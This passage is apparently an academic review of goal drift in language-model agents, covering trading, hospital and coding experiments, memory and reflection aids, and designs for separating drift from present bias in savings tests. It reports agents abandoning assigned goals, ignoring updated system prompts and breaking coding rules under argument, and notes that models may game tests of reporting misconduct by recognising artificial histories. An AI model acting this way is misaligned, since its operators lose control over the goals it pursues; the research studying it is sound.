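The experiment tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. With a system prompt that only stated the goal, action scores after 30 quarters of pressure ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the two more capable models, drifted furthest from the profit goal, with scores above 0.9.

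A stronger prompt included the statement that the assigned goal was the agent's "one and only goal" and an instruction to ignore the other goal completely. This prompt reduced drift significantly in every case and almost eliminated it when the agent faced only pressure. The scores for the weaker prompt probably overstate the effect of pressure, because the runs without pressure used the stronger prompt, so some of the difference may have existed from the first quarter.

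The stronger prompt did not always prevent drift when agents had to return from a temporary goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after pursuing a temporary goal for 16 quarters, even without competing messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better, with an action score of zero in all 240 of its runs with a temporary goal. In some of these runs, the temporary phase lasted 64 quarters, which took up about 90,000 tokens on average across the four models.

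Agents were generally worse at selling old stocks than at buying the right new ones. Without competing messages, Claude 3.5 Haiku's score for drift through action stayed near zero after a temporary phase, but its score for drift through inaction rose as that phase became longer. An agent in a savings test could make a similar mistake if its plan required cancelling something, such as an automatic purchase it had set up earlier.

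At the end of these runs, Arike and colleagues asked the agents what goal they were following. Models with higher drift scores named the wrong goal more often. But an agent could name the wrong goal and still recall its instructions. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku described both phases correctly, then wrote that it had eventually abandoned the environmental limits and was now concerned only with returns.

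### Evidence that agents imitate their history

A longer temporary phase lengthens the context and adds more examples of the agent pursuing a goal that is wrong for the next phase. Arike and colleagues changed the history in several ways to find out whether the length or the examples contributed more to drift.

| Change to the history | Effect on drift |
|---|---|
| Replaced the temporary phase with one repeated fragment of text of the same total length | Much lower, except for Claude 3.5 Haiku's failure to sell |
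| Replaced the agent's messages and trades in that phase with random strings | Higher as the number of random messages grew |
| Had GPT-4o mini continue Claude 3.5 Sonnet's history | Lower than with its own history |
| Had Claude 3.5 Sonnet continue GPT-4o mini's history | Action score above zero for the first time |
| Emptied the context but kept the portfolio | No clear increase after longer phases |

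The first and last rows suggest that neither the length of the text nor a complicated portfolio was the main cause. Arike and colleagues conclude that agents mostly imitated the patterns in their context, but describe the evidence as suggestive. Most correlations between these tests and the original results were not statistically significant, and neither were most differences in the runs with swapped histories. The test with random strings also measures something slightly different from drift, because an agent that copies random strings makes no trades and so gets the maximum score without pursuing the old goal.

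Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, separated the effect of the context's length from the effect of its content more cleanly. A model received a list of words with a number for each. On every turn it saw one of the words and had to add that word's number to a running total. The researchers wrote the model's earlier answers themselves, varied how many were wrong, and checked whether the model added correctly on turn 100. The history was always the same length, so any difference in accuracy had to come from its content.

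Models made more mistakes on turn 100 when more of their earlier answers were wrong. Length alone also made smaller models less accurate, as they did worse on turn 100 than on turn 1 even after a perfect history. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect after 100 correct turns but less accurate when the history contained errors. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were unaffected even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers.

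A model can also carry a single error forward for many steps. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B keep a ledger and number each record. It made no numbering mistakes in 8,000 steps. When Serval raised one of its earlier numbers by 10, its numbering was still 10 too high about 20 steps later in all 20 runs. An agent that once recorded 10 tokens too many in its savings account could likewise save too little for months with no change in its preferences.

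In the same study, when Serval inserted irrelevant text before each new record, the model miscounted in all 20 runs, although its own long history had caused no miscounting. Filler text used to make contexts equally long in a savings test could therefore cause errors that look like drift. Researchers could check for this by asking the agent to report its balance and the date before it chooses.

Drift can level off as a conversation continues. *Drift No More?* (2025) found this in both artificial rewriting tasks and simulated customer service. A test that compares two long contexts could therefore miss drift that occurred before the shorter one ended.

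### Newer models can inherit drift

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. The agents had to maximise profits for 30 quarters while reading messages about environmental harm. GPT-4o mini drifted again, but the newer models showed almost no drift.

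The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept moving towards low-emission stocks, although the system prompt still told them to maximise profits. The versions of Gemini and Claude that reasoned before acting usually recognised the right goal but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini returned to it consistently.

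This suggests that the models scored near zero in the first test partly because their good early choices gave them examples to follow. However, every model took over the same GPT-4o mini run, so a different history might have produced a different ranking.

Agents often work from logs that they did not write. *History Anchors* (2026) notes that a planning model, a model that uses tools and a model that checks the results may all read the same record of past actions. A savings agent could inherit a log from an older model that had been spending freely. If the new model copied that spending, a researcher who looked only at its choices might wrongly conclude that it was impatient.

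A model may also recognise that it did not write its supposed history. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this matters for tests of whether models stop and report earlier misconduct, because a model could pass by reporting only misconduct in histories it recognised as artificial. In the trading experiment, a model might likewise reject GPT-4o mini's history more easily than its own.

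Menon and colleagues also tested models with their own histories. After an agent had spent 15 quarters maximising profits, the researchers changed the goal in its system prompt to minimising emissions and left the rest of the context unchanged. The GPT and Gemini models reliably followed the new goal for the next ten quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept maximising profits. The version of Claude that reasoned before acting usually switched, and in one run it wrote that it had been doing "the complete opposite of my mandate".

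This goal-reversal test is good evidence that an agent's history can outweigh its current instructions. But continuing with the old goal is in some ways the opposite of breaking a plan, since the agent keeps doing what it had been doing. Some of the models may also have detected that the prompt contradicted the history and treated the history as the better guide to what the user wanted.

### When agents name the right goal but don't follow it

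The update also included temporary goals. Agents minimised emissions for 16 or 32 quarters, then had to switch to maximising profits. Newer models consistently recognised when to switch, and most drifted little over the next ten quarters. After the 32-quarter phase, Qwen3-235B and both versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had noticeably higher drift scores than the others.

The models had more trouble when they took over after GPT-4o mini had completed the temporary phase and traded for another ten quarters. With the shorter temporary phase, only GPT-5.1 and the reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash consistently eliminated the drift within ten quarters, and with the longer one, only GPT-5.1 did. Most of the others named the right goal and invested new money in profitable stocks, but kept the low-emission stocks they had inherited.

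Menon and colleagues calculated drift from what an agent held at each step, using this formula:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money invested for the goal − money invested against it) / total budget

Suppose an agent inherits 90 tokens of low-emission stocks and correctly invests 10 new tokens in profitable ones. Its score is 0.5 − 0.5 × (10 − 90)/100 = 0.9. It would have scored 1 if it had bought more low-emission stocks instead. Researchers therefore need to look at purchases and sales separately to tell whether an agent has adopted the wrong goal or failed to undo the effects of an earlier one.

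The instructions may not always have made clear that the agents were supposed to sell. In one run, Qwen3-235B called some of its old stocks "prime candidates for sale" but kept them because it had received no explicit order to sell. GPT-5 mini adhered imperfectly to its goal after taking over from GPT-4o mini, but it adhered consistently when the system prompt said that the budget included money already invested. The clearer prompt had little effect on most of the other models, so unclear instructions explain only some of the drift.

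How closely a model follows instructions at the start of a task is also a poor guide to how well it resists drift. In another test, the system prompt assigned the profit goal, and the user immediately asked for low emissions instead. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini followed the system prompt in every run. Qwen3-235B came next, though it was among the models that inherited drift most easily. The Gemini models usually followed the user in this test but adopted the new system prompt in the goal-reversal test. Similarly, a firm statement in month 0 of a savings test would be weak evidence of how a long history might affect the choice in month 3.

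### Drift or a response to new information?

In a hospital version of the experiment, Menon and colleagues told agents to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, whatever their condition. The agents then received reports of deaths and warnings of criminal charges. Most of the recent models still followed the instruction over 45 steps, and when given GPT-4o mini's history, they recovered more easily than in the trading experiment. The researchers suggest that sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. The experiment would count an agent as drifting if it moved a dying patient forward, even though the agent might have a good reason to reconsider its instructions.

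In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave programming agents 12 requests and a rule that favoured one value over another, such as speed over security. The code contained comments with arguments against the rule. GPT-5 mini broke the rule favouring speed in every run by the ninth request when the arguments were based on security, but it rarely broke a rule favouring security when they were based on speed. Claude Haiku 4.5 also broke some rules more readily when the arguments were based on security or privacy.

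These agents usually drifted towards values the models already seemed to favour. Every request both lengthened the context and repeated the arguments, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. Without the comments, GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 also broke a rule about convenience more often over time. A second check found no sign that they did so deliberately, so they may have become worse at following it.

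Some comments also claimed that new legal requirements took effect immediately. An agent that believed them had learned something relevant, so changing course would not violate time consistency. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), a review of evaluation methods, concludes that goal drift still has no standard criterion and that distinguishing it from acceptable adaptation remains an open problem.

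### Drift from plans the agents wrote

In the trading, hospital and programming-rule experiments, the researchers assigned goals to the agents instead of having them write their own plans. The instructions stayed in the system prompt, so the agents could reread them at every step. An agent's own plan may disappear when the software shortens the agent's context, and the agent may treat the plan as less binding than an instruction. An agent that keeps to an assigned goal therefore won't necessarily keep to its own plan.

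*3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about how well models released since mid-2026 follow their own plans. Agents planned and then built 3D browser games. Their runs averaged about 1,000 model calls, and the software condensed their context several times along the way. The researchers divided each run into quarters and sampled up to eight operations, such as file edits, from each quarter. Another model judged whether each operation served the assigned task and whether it fitted the agent's first plan. The table shows the percentages for the largest tasks.

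| Model | Served the task, first quarter | Served the task, last quarter | Fitted the plan, first quarter | Fitted the plan, last quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 100 | 100 | 100 | 91.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 84.5 | 96.2 | 100 | 98.6 |

None of the models drifted away from the task. GPT-6.1 Sol departed from its plan more often near the end, but nearly all of this work still served the task. Typically, the agents were working on additions that had been approved after they wrote the plan. Kimi K3 scored low in the first quarter largely because it broke rules about how to work, such as by starting to code when it was supposed to be planning.

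Oota and colleagues found much lower percentages, with agents completing every step of their plans in only 12 to 68 percent of runs, but they used a stricter measure. An agent that plans ten features and builds only eight could score 100 percent here if every operation it carried out fit the plan, but it would fail the stricter test. The agents also had instructions to carry out the approved plan, and they were offered no smaller reward. No one appears to have repeated the trading experiment with models released since mid-2026.

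### How to distinguish drift from present bias

Drift should grow with the context, at least at first, and its direction should depend on what the history contains. Present bias should depend on how close a reward is and always favour the sooner one. The trading results fit drift better, because agents moved both from profit to low emissions and from low emissions to profit, and neither goal offered an earlier reward.

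Drift towards spending and present bias are easy to confuse in a long savings simulation because the context grows while the reward gets closer. Suppose 80 percent of agents plan in month 0 to wait for the 120 tokens, but only 60 percent wait when month 3 arrives. The table shows the percentage of agents that might choose the later reward under each explanation if the researcher varied the length of the history and the date of the sooner reward separately.

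| Cause | Short history, 100 in a month | Short history, 100 now | Long history, 100 in a month | Long history, 100 now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | 80 | 80 | 60 | 60 |
| Present bias | 80 | 60 | 80 | 60 |
| Both | 80 | 60 | 60 | 40 |

An ordinary simulation compares only the first and last columns, where drift and present bias produce the same fall from 80 to 60 percent. The middle columns help tell drift from present bias. In the third, the researcher delays both rewards at the end of the task, as in the earlier check for present bias. If more agents wait there than in the last column, the length of the history can't be the reason, because it is the same in both.

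The effect of an immediate reward may also depend on the length of the history. If the percentage falls only in the last column, a long context has made the agent more sensitive to an immediate reward. This could happen if agents do not look as far ahead when their histories grow. Neither drift nor present bias alone would describe that result well.

The researcher can test for imitation by keeping the length of the history fixed and changing its content. One group of agents could have a history of 50 small deposits, and another a history of 50 small purchases. If agents imitate their history, the first group should wait more often than the second, even when both rewards are a month away. Present bias should make both groups less willing to wait when the 100 tokens become available immediately. The two histories should leave the agents with the same balance and the same experience of the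 payer, since a difference in either could give them a good reason to choose differently.

Imitation can also hide present bias. An agent with β = 0.7 may make another deposit because it is continuing a long pattern of deposits, much as the "I wait" answers in the marshmallow experiments may have encouraged more waiting. It may even keep saving after reaching its target, the opposite of what present bias predicts. A test that uses only histories of careful saving could therefore make an agent seem more time-consistent than it is.

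The timing of the switch can also help distinguish drift from a preference for sooner rewards. The researcher can copy the agent each month and ask the copy what it plans to do in month 3, so the answers never enter the original's context. A quasi-hyperbolic agent should switch only when the 100 tokens become available, while drift would more likely gradually reduce the share of copies that plan to wait. But a hyperbolic agent can also switch early, so an early switch does not rule out a preference for sooner rewards. To tell a hyperbolic agent from one that has drifted, the researcher can give fresh instances the month-2 offer without the long history. Instances of the hyperbolic agent would still choose the 100 tokens, while instances of an agent whose plan had changed because of its history would choose the 120.

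## Do memory and reflection help agents keep their plans?

Evidence that memory and reflection help language models keep their plans is mixed. Memory seems like it should help, since an agent is less likely to follow a plan it has lost. But in most of the games researchers tried, agents with a longer record of past rounds cooperated less, and written reflection sometimes led models to worse choices. Removing the earlier reward in advance is more dependable, but the agent then no longer makes the later choice.

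| Aid | How it could preserve a plan | How it could undermine a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the full history | The agent can reread the plan and its reasons | Other text surrounds the plan, and the agent may imitate its own mistakes |
| Storing the plan as a note | The plan survives when software shortens the context | The note may be wrong, out of date or never retrieved |
| Reflecting before acting | The agent can recall the plan and check that waiting still pays | The agent reopens a settled question and may talk itself out of waiting |
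| Binding the later choice | The earlier reward is gone or costs more to take | The agent can't respond if circumstances change |

None of the studies below recorded both whether an agent planned to wait for a reward due on a set date and what it later chose, so they provide only indirect evidence about saving.

### Longer histories and cooperation

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) varied how much of a game's history agents could see. Copies of the same model played each other for 500 rounds. In each round, an agent saw the moves and payoffs from up to 80 previous rounds, wrote some reasoning and chose a move. The researchers prompted each agent to maximise its long-run total payoff and told it there was a 99 percent chance of another round. The study covered seven models, four games and nine history lengths, with three runs of each combination.

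In all four games, agents earn more if everyone cooperates than if everyone defects, but each agent is tempted to defect. In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents get 200 points each for cooperating and 100 each for defecting, while an agent that defects against a cooperator gets 300. The trust game is similar but has different payoffs. In the public goods game, three agents each keep a point or put it in a pool, which grows by half before they share it equally. In the traveler's dilemma, two agents each claim 2 to 5 points, and claiming 5 counts as cooperating. Both receive the lower claim, but if the claims differ, the agent that claimed more loses 2 points and the other gains 2.

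The table shows how often agents cooperated, in percent, when they could see 2 rounds and when they could see 80.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 100 → 100 | 74 → 53 | 70 → 35 | 51 → 10 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92 → 21 | 44 → 5 | 42 → 3 | 29 → 3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100 → 100 | 75 → 4 | 93 → 13 | 93 → 7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 51 → 7 |
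| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 100 → 100 | 83 → 46 | 99 → 100 | 45 → 2 |
| Mistral-7B | 97 → 85 | 75 → 50 | 25 → 17 | 38 → 35 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 100 → 100 | 99 → 98 | 89 → 8 | 98 → 98 |

Liu and colleagues report that cooperation fell as the history grew in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, an effect they call a "memory curse". The drops ranged from 3 percentage points for Mistral to 85 for GPT-OSS-120B, both in the trust game. They say cooperation stayed at 95 percent or higher in the other 10 combinations, although Qwen dipped to 90 percent in the trust game when it saw 10 rounds.

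GPT-OSS-120B still cooperated more with some history than with none. It cooperated in 3 percent of trust-game choices with no history, 93 percent with two rounds of history, and 7 percent with 80 rounds.

The researchers also paired agents that had histories of different lengths. In the trust game, a Llama-4-Scout agent that saw two past rounds cooperated 32 percent of the time, while its partner, which saw 80, cooperated 4 percent of the time. Both agents used the same model and played the same game, so the longer history probably caused most of the difference.

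Present bias is an unlikely explanation for these results. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that defects against a cooperator gains 100 points immediately. If the partner then defects for the rest of the game, the agent loses 100 points in each later round. With a 99 percent chance of continuing after each round, the game lasts 99 more rounds on average, so the expected loss is 9,900 points. An agent with a present bias of β = 0.7 would value that loss at 6,930 points. An agent that understood this would defect only if it expected its partner to defect anyway.

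### Replaced memories and forward-looking reasoning

Liu and colleagues rewrote the history to test whether its length or its content mattered. In the trust game, they kept it at 80 rounds but replaced the oldest 78 with invented records of both agents cooperating.

| Model | 2 real rounds only | 80 real rounds | 78 invented and 2 real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 51% | 7% | 97% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 45% | 2% | 88% |
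| Gemma-3-12B | 51% | 10% | 84% |
| Mistral-7B | 38% | 35% | 45% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 29% | 3% | 36% |

The prompts in the last two columns are about the same length, so length alone can't explain the fall in cooperation. All five models cooperated more with the invented history than with only two rounds of real history. But the invented history gave each agent evidence that its partner was trustworthy, which is a good reason to cooperate. The test therefore doesn't show that agents reasoned badly about the real history.

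The agents' written reasoning also changed as the history grew. When it went from 2 to 80 rounds, words about cooperation, such as "trust" and "sustain", fell from 35.6 to 15.3 per thousand in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning. Words about danger, such as "betray" and "risk", became slightly less common. A separate count compared forward-looking terms with terms about following the past or avoiding risk. With 80 rounds of history, the forward-looking ratio averaged 0.504 in the combinations that kept cooperating and 0.340 in the others. The difference in wording could be a cause of the decline in cooperation or a result of it, since an agent that has decided to defect has less reason to write about future cooperation.

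The researchers tested this more directly by fine-tuning Mistral-7B on 1,751 passages of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. With 80 rounds to consider, the model's cooperation rose from 50 to nearly 100 percent in that game, from 35 to 100 percent in the trust game, from 85 to 100 percent in the prisoner's dilemma, and from 17 to 96 percent in the traveler's dilemma. The researchers selected the passages for their style of reasoning, not the move they led to, but 98 percent of passages in that style ended in cooperation. The model may therefore have learned to cooperate in general rather than to think ahead.

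*The Memory Curse* recorded agents' executed choices and reasoning, but not their plans. The history agents saw contained only moves and payoffs, so an agent that had decided to forgive its partner could not reread that decision. Any lesson about saving has to be inferred, and the most likely one concerns trust. An agent that sees several late payments in its history might stop waiting for promised tokens, while a long record of prompt payment could make it more willing to wait. Either response could be reasonable and need not involve a change in how the agent discounts delay.

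### Notes and memory modules

An agent can use notes to keep its plan without keeping the rest of its history. In the business tasks of *EconEvals*, an agent works for 100 periods, each in a new chat session with the same initial instructions. It has tools to write notes and read them in later sessions. Other tools return past results, such as prices and profits, so the agent can still look up the data behind its plan if it loses the plan.

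The pricing task suits a study of plans because its score counts only the last 50 periods. An agent might write that it will experiment with prices early and use what it learns later. The software records both the notes and the prices, so a researcher could compare the two. But all the agents in the main tests had the notes tools, so their scores can't show whether the notes helped them follow a strategy.

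In *EconAI*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave simulated households a more elaborate memory. A long-term bank stores dated summaries of events, and the software retrieves those that seem relevant to the current situation. A short-term bank holds the recent context. GPT-4o-mini uses both to decide how much a household should work and consume.

*EconAI* tested agents without historical memory, and the simulated unemployment rate fluctuated sharply over ten years. This suggests that memory steadied the agents' choices about work, but the paper reports only the economy-wide rate. Steadier employment could mean that households followed long-term plans, repeated earlier choices or overreacted less to recent news.

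The software also keeps an index of economic sentiment and uses it to raise or lower the model's proposed consumption when the model's confidence is low. A household could therefore spend less than it planned even if the model still proposed the original amount. To detect this, a researcher would need to log the model's proposal as well as the final purchase.

*The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests notes against full histories more directly. One model wrote a summary of up to 4,096 bytes for each history without knowing the later questions. On LongMemEval-S, a set of questions about long chat histories, DeepSeek Flash scored 39 percent with the summary, 41 percent with passages found by search, 60 percent with both and 67 percent with the full history. On LoCoMo, another set of conversations, the summary and search together slightly outscored the full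 history (0.552 against 0.535), with about 7 percent as much input per question.

These tests measured recall, and an agent that recalls its plan may still depart from it. But they suggest that a short note should link to the original record. A note that says "wait for the 120" is less useful in month 3 if the agent can't look up why it wanted to wait.

### When the stored plan is out of date

Following a stored plan can be a mistake. Lin and colleagues give an example with three linked projects. An agent can reuse the first project's code if it is complete and the second project's audit if its receipt is valid. It can release the third project only if both conditions hold. The agent stores a correct plan, but a notice then invalidates the audit receipt.

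In the example, each condition initially had a 50 percent chance of being met. A wrong decision about the first or second project adds 0.25 to the loss, and a wrong decision about the release adds 0.5. If the agent follows its old plan after the notice, its expected loss is 0.25. If it discards everything and starts again, its expected loss is 0.125 because it may repeat finished work. If it changes only the parts that depend on the receipt, its loss is zero.

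In the savings example, suppose the agent's note says to wait for 120 tokens because the agent needs them for a software licence. If the licence is cancelled, the agent should reconsider that purpose but still remember that the payer is reliable and the offer is good. Recording the reason for the plan makes it easier to revise only the part that has changed.

Lin and colleagues also describe failures in real software and research projects whose histories exceeded six million tokens. In one, a model revised its memory for one project and dropped a paragraph that another project needed, even though it would have fitted within the size limit. In another, a rewritten memory listed a piece of work as complete without any evidence. This happened to be true, but with a similar error in its memory, an agent in a savings test might believe it had already locked in the 120 tokens and never do so.

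Their simpler test with two projects shows how scoring can create apparent errors. One project had a completed audit that the agent should not repeat. A strict check accepted only the word "reuse", but some outputs said "hold", which also kept the audit off the to-do list. Of 28 outputs, 17 passed the strict check and 22 passed a check of the practical consequences. A researcher comparing a stored plan with a later action should therefore compare their practical effects, not only their wording.

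In the goal-reversal test of the trading experiments, some models also erred by following the record and kept pursuing the old goal. A savings test that rewards only waiting would score this kind of rigidity as success.

### Reflection can help or mislead

An agent that reflects may notice that its plan still makes sense, or it may argue against the plan. In the marshmallow experiments, requiring agents to ask themselves questions made them somewhat more likely to take the smaller reward. In the questionnaires about money, written reasoning affected two related models differently.

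*The Memory Curse* also tested agents that chose without writing any reasoning. In its best-known comparison, Llama-3.3-70B played the trust game with 80 rounds in view and cooperated 100 percent of the time without reasoning, but 7 percent with it. Reasoning reduced the model's cooperation more in this game than in any other. Across all 28 combinations of model and game at that history length, agents cooperated more without reasoning in 17, less in 4 and equally in 7. One of the 4 was Gemma in the public goods game, where it never cooperated without reasoning but did so 53 percent of the time with it.

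An agent may also reflect after a task and store what it learned. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, tested whether these lessons lead to bad decisions after bad luck. A scripted agent chose between a tool that had succeeded in 80 to 93 percent of past runs and one that had succeeded in 50 to 70 percent. In the main case, it chose the better tool, which then failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson from this run. A new session of the same model received the full record of both tools, the latest failure and the lesson, then named the tool it would use next.

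Averaged over 11 models, the new session chose the worse tool in 11.6 percent of cases when it was given the lesson. When an irrelevant note replaced the lesson but the record and the failure stayed the same, it did so in 0.4 percent. The effect was much smaller when the record stated that failures were independent. Without that statement, a recent failure could reasonably be evidence that the better tool had developed a fault.

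Six of the models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, showed the effect clearly. It was small or absent in the other five: three Claude models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Asking the writer to judge whether the original decision had been sound reduced the average rate of bad choices from 11.6 to 7.5 percent. Using the same instruction after both successes and failures, and letting the writer say that nothing needed to change, reduced the rate to 3.1 percent.

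The study recorded only stated choices of tools, not plans or actions. But a savings agent could make the same mistake. If one payment arrives late by chance, the agent might write "do not rely on delayed payments" and take the 100 tokens the next time it has the choice. This would look like present bias, even though the cause was a poor lesson about the payer.

### Imagining future events

Psychologists sometimes ask people to imagine a specific future event before they choose between money now and more money later. Reviews of human studies have found that this exercise, called episodic future thinking, tends to make people more patient. Peñaloza Guamán (2026) tried a similar exercise with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in *Simulación del Descuento Hiperbólico mediante Grandes Modelos de Lenguaje (LLMs)*, a thesis at the University of Cuenca in Ecuador.

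The researcher assigned the present bias in this study by having the model play one of three characters, each written to have a different level of it: an accountant with ample savings, an ordinary person who answers by intuition, and a self-employed worker with irregular income and two debts. Each character answered 15 questions about whether to take $20, $80 or $300 now or a larger sum after 1 to 24 months.

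| Character | Estimated β without the exercise | Change with the exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Accountant | 0.997 | +0.003 |
| Ordinary person | 0.687 | +0.125 |
| Worker with debts | 0.325 | +0.311 |

These estimates don't show that Gemini itself has present bias. They may not even show that the characters do, because the indebted worker pays 95 percent annual interest on a credit card and so has good reason to want money immediately. According to the thesis, its measure is also closer to a general discount factor than to β in the strict sense.

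The effect of the exercise depended on its wording. When the ordinary person answered questions one at a time, a text about future regret changed 82 percent of the choices, one about a future reward changed 75 percent, a vivid description of the future changed 34 percent, and a neutral text changed none. The thesis calls the regret text the only effective version, but in its figures the reward text seems to have worked nearly as well. Both may work partly by indicating to the model which answer is better.

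One part of the study gave agents a persistent memory over five sessions. The ordinary characters that received the coaching exercise chose the later reward 61 percent of the time before any coaching, and 80 percent of the time by the fifth session. Characters with the same kind of memory but no exercise stayed near 60 percent, so memory alone did not make them more patient. The researcher measured choices before each session's exercise, so the increase among the coached characters probably came from remembering earlier coaching.

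This part of the study had only 20 agents, and the study used one model and recorded hypothetical choices. It did not record plans, so it doesn't show whether imagining the future would help an agent keep a plan.

### Binding the later choice

A commitment device limits what an agent can do later or makes some options more expensive. With the tokens, it could take three forms:

- **A locked account** holds the 120 tokens until month 4 and offers nothing in month 3.
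- **A penalty** charges the agent a fee if it takes the 100.
- **Code that removes the early option** schedules the claim on the 120 and disables the function that pays out the 100.

An agent's willingness to pay for a commitment depends on what it expects to do later. This makes it more informative than enforcing the plan with software, which doesn't show why the agent would have departed from it. The table shows the most that different agents should pay in month 0 to lock in the 120 tokens, if they all have δ = 0.95.

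| Agent | What it expects to do in month 3 | Most it would pay |
|---|---|---|
| No present bias or noise | Wait | 0 |
| β = 0.7, naive | Wait | 0 |
| β = 0.7, believes its β is 0.9 | Wait | 0 |
| β = 0.7, sophisticated | Take the 100 | 8.4 tokens |
| No present bias, expects to slip in a fifth of runs | Usually wait | 2.4 tokens |

In month 0, the sophisticated agent values the 120 at 68.4 tokens and the 100 at 60.0, so the lock is worth 8.4 tokens to it. The last agent expects to make random errors. It values waiting at 12 tokens more than taking the 100, so avoiding a one-in-five chance of losing that difference is worth 2.4 tokens.

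Demand for a lock therefore shows that an agent expects to depart from its plan, but not why. To separate the two reasons, the researcher can offer the same lock for a later choice in which both rewards will still be a month away. The sophisticated agent expects to wait in that case and has no use for the lock, but the agent that fears random errors would still choose it.

A penalty can leave an agent worse off if the agent underestimates its bias. An agent with β = 0.7 that believes its β is 0.8 expects to value the 120 at 91.2 tokens in month 3. A 10-token penalty for taking the 100 would reduce that option to 90, so the agent may choose this penalty and expect to wait. But in month 3 it values the 120 at only 79.8, so it takes the 100 and loses 10 tokens. It would need a penalty above 20.2 tokens to wait. It ends up with 90 tokens, 10 fewer than it would have had with no commitment.

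People seldom pay for such devices, and the participants in the Berkeley experiment on work seldom did either. Laibson (2015), in *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?*, offers an explanation that can hold even if people are present-biased. He considers a person with β = 0.7 who has to do a one-hour task and loses $5 for each day of delay. The effort costs between $0 and $40 depending on the day, with an average of $20.

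Even if the person knows about their bias and the commitment is free, they prefer not to set a deadline. Without one, they may procrastinate, but they can also wait for a day when the task is easy. When a deadline is worth having, a small fee or inconvenience can cancel the benefit. If they believe their β is 0.85, the benefit seems even smaller to them. Laibson concludes that demand for commitment is a special case, not a general consequence of present bias.

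Some of these reasons should matter less in a controlled test of a language-model agent, because the researcher can tell the agent that nothing relevant will change before month 3, and setting up a lock takes one function call. An agent that still refuses a free lock may be naive, have no present bias or not understand the offer. An agent that accepts may do so only because commitment sounds prudent. The researcher can check for this by also offering a lock on the smaller reward, since an agent that accepts both is not responding to a forecast of its own choices.

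A commitment also carries the greatest risk of holding an agent to an outdated plan, because the agent can't change course. If the payer is about to go bankrupt in month 3, a reflective agent with an accurate note can take the 100 tokens, but an agent with a locked account can't. The researcher could let the lock open when outside software confirms a specified emergency. If the agent decides what counts as an emergency, it again faces the temptation to take the earlier reward.

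### An experiment that crosses memory with reflection

If a study adds a note restating the plan and a reflection step at the same time, we can't tell which one made the difference. A better design uses four groups. All the agents state their plan in month 0. In month 3, half see the plan again and the rest see an unrelated note of the same length. Within each half, some agents write about the choice before acting and the others act immediately. The instruction to reflect should not recommend waiting, or the study would test persuasion rather than reflection.

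Suppose that 60 percent of agents that planned to wait actually do so without either aid. The table shows five possible results.

| Plan hidden, no reflection | Plan hidden, reflection | Plan shown, no reflection | Plan shown, reflection | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 80% | 80% | Agents had lost track of the plan |
| 60% | 80% | 60% | 80% | Agents needed to work out the value of waiting again |
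| 60% | 60% | 60% | 80% | Agents use the plan only when they stop to think about it |
| 60% | 60% | 80% | 60% | Agents follow a visible plan until they reconsider it |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | Neither a lost plan nor a lack of reflection is the main problem |

Studies that test memory and reflection separately would miss the third and fourth results. With 200 runs in each group, the 20-point interaction in the third row would be about three times its standard error. Reliably detecting a 10-point interaction would take around 700 runs in each group.

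The last result would fit present bias, but it would also fit distrust of the payer or a general change in the agent's preferences. Delaying both rewards and putting the tokens in an account the agent can inspect, as in the direct test, would help separate these explanations.

Two further versions of the experiment would test what kind of plan-keeping the aids produce. In the first, some agents see a plan that another agent wrote, which makes the opposite choice from their own. If they follow it as readily as their own plan, the note works as an instruction, and a high rate of waiting is better evidence that agents follow visible text than that they keep to an earlier decision.

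In the second, a message in month 3 warns that the 120-token payment has a 30 percent chance of failing, which is a good reason to take the 100. If showing agents the plan makes them wait more often despite this warning, it has made them rigid. If reflection makes them wait when the payment is safe but take the 100 when it is not, it has helped them judge whether to keep the plan.
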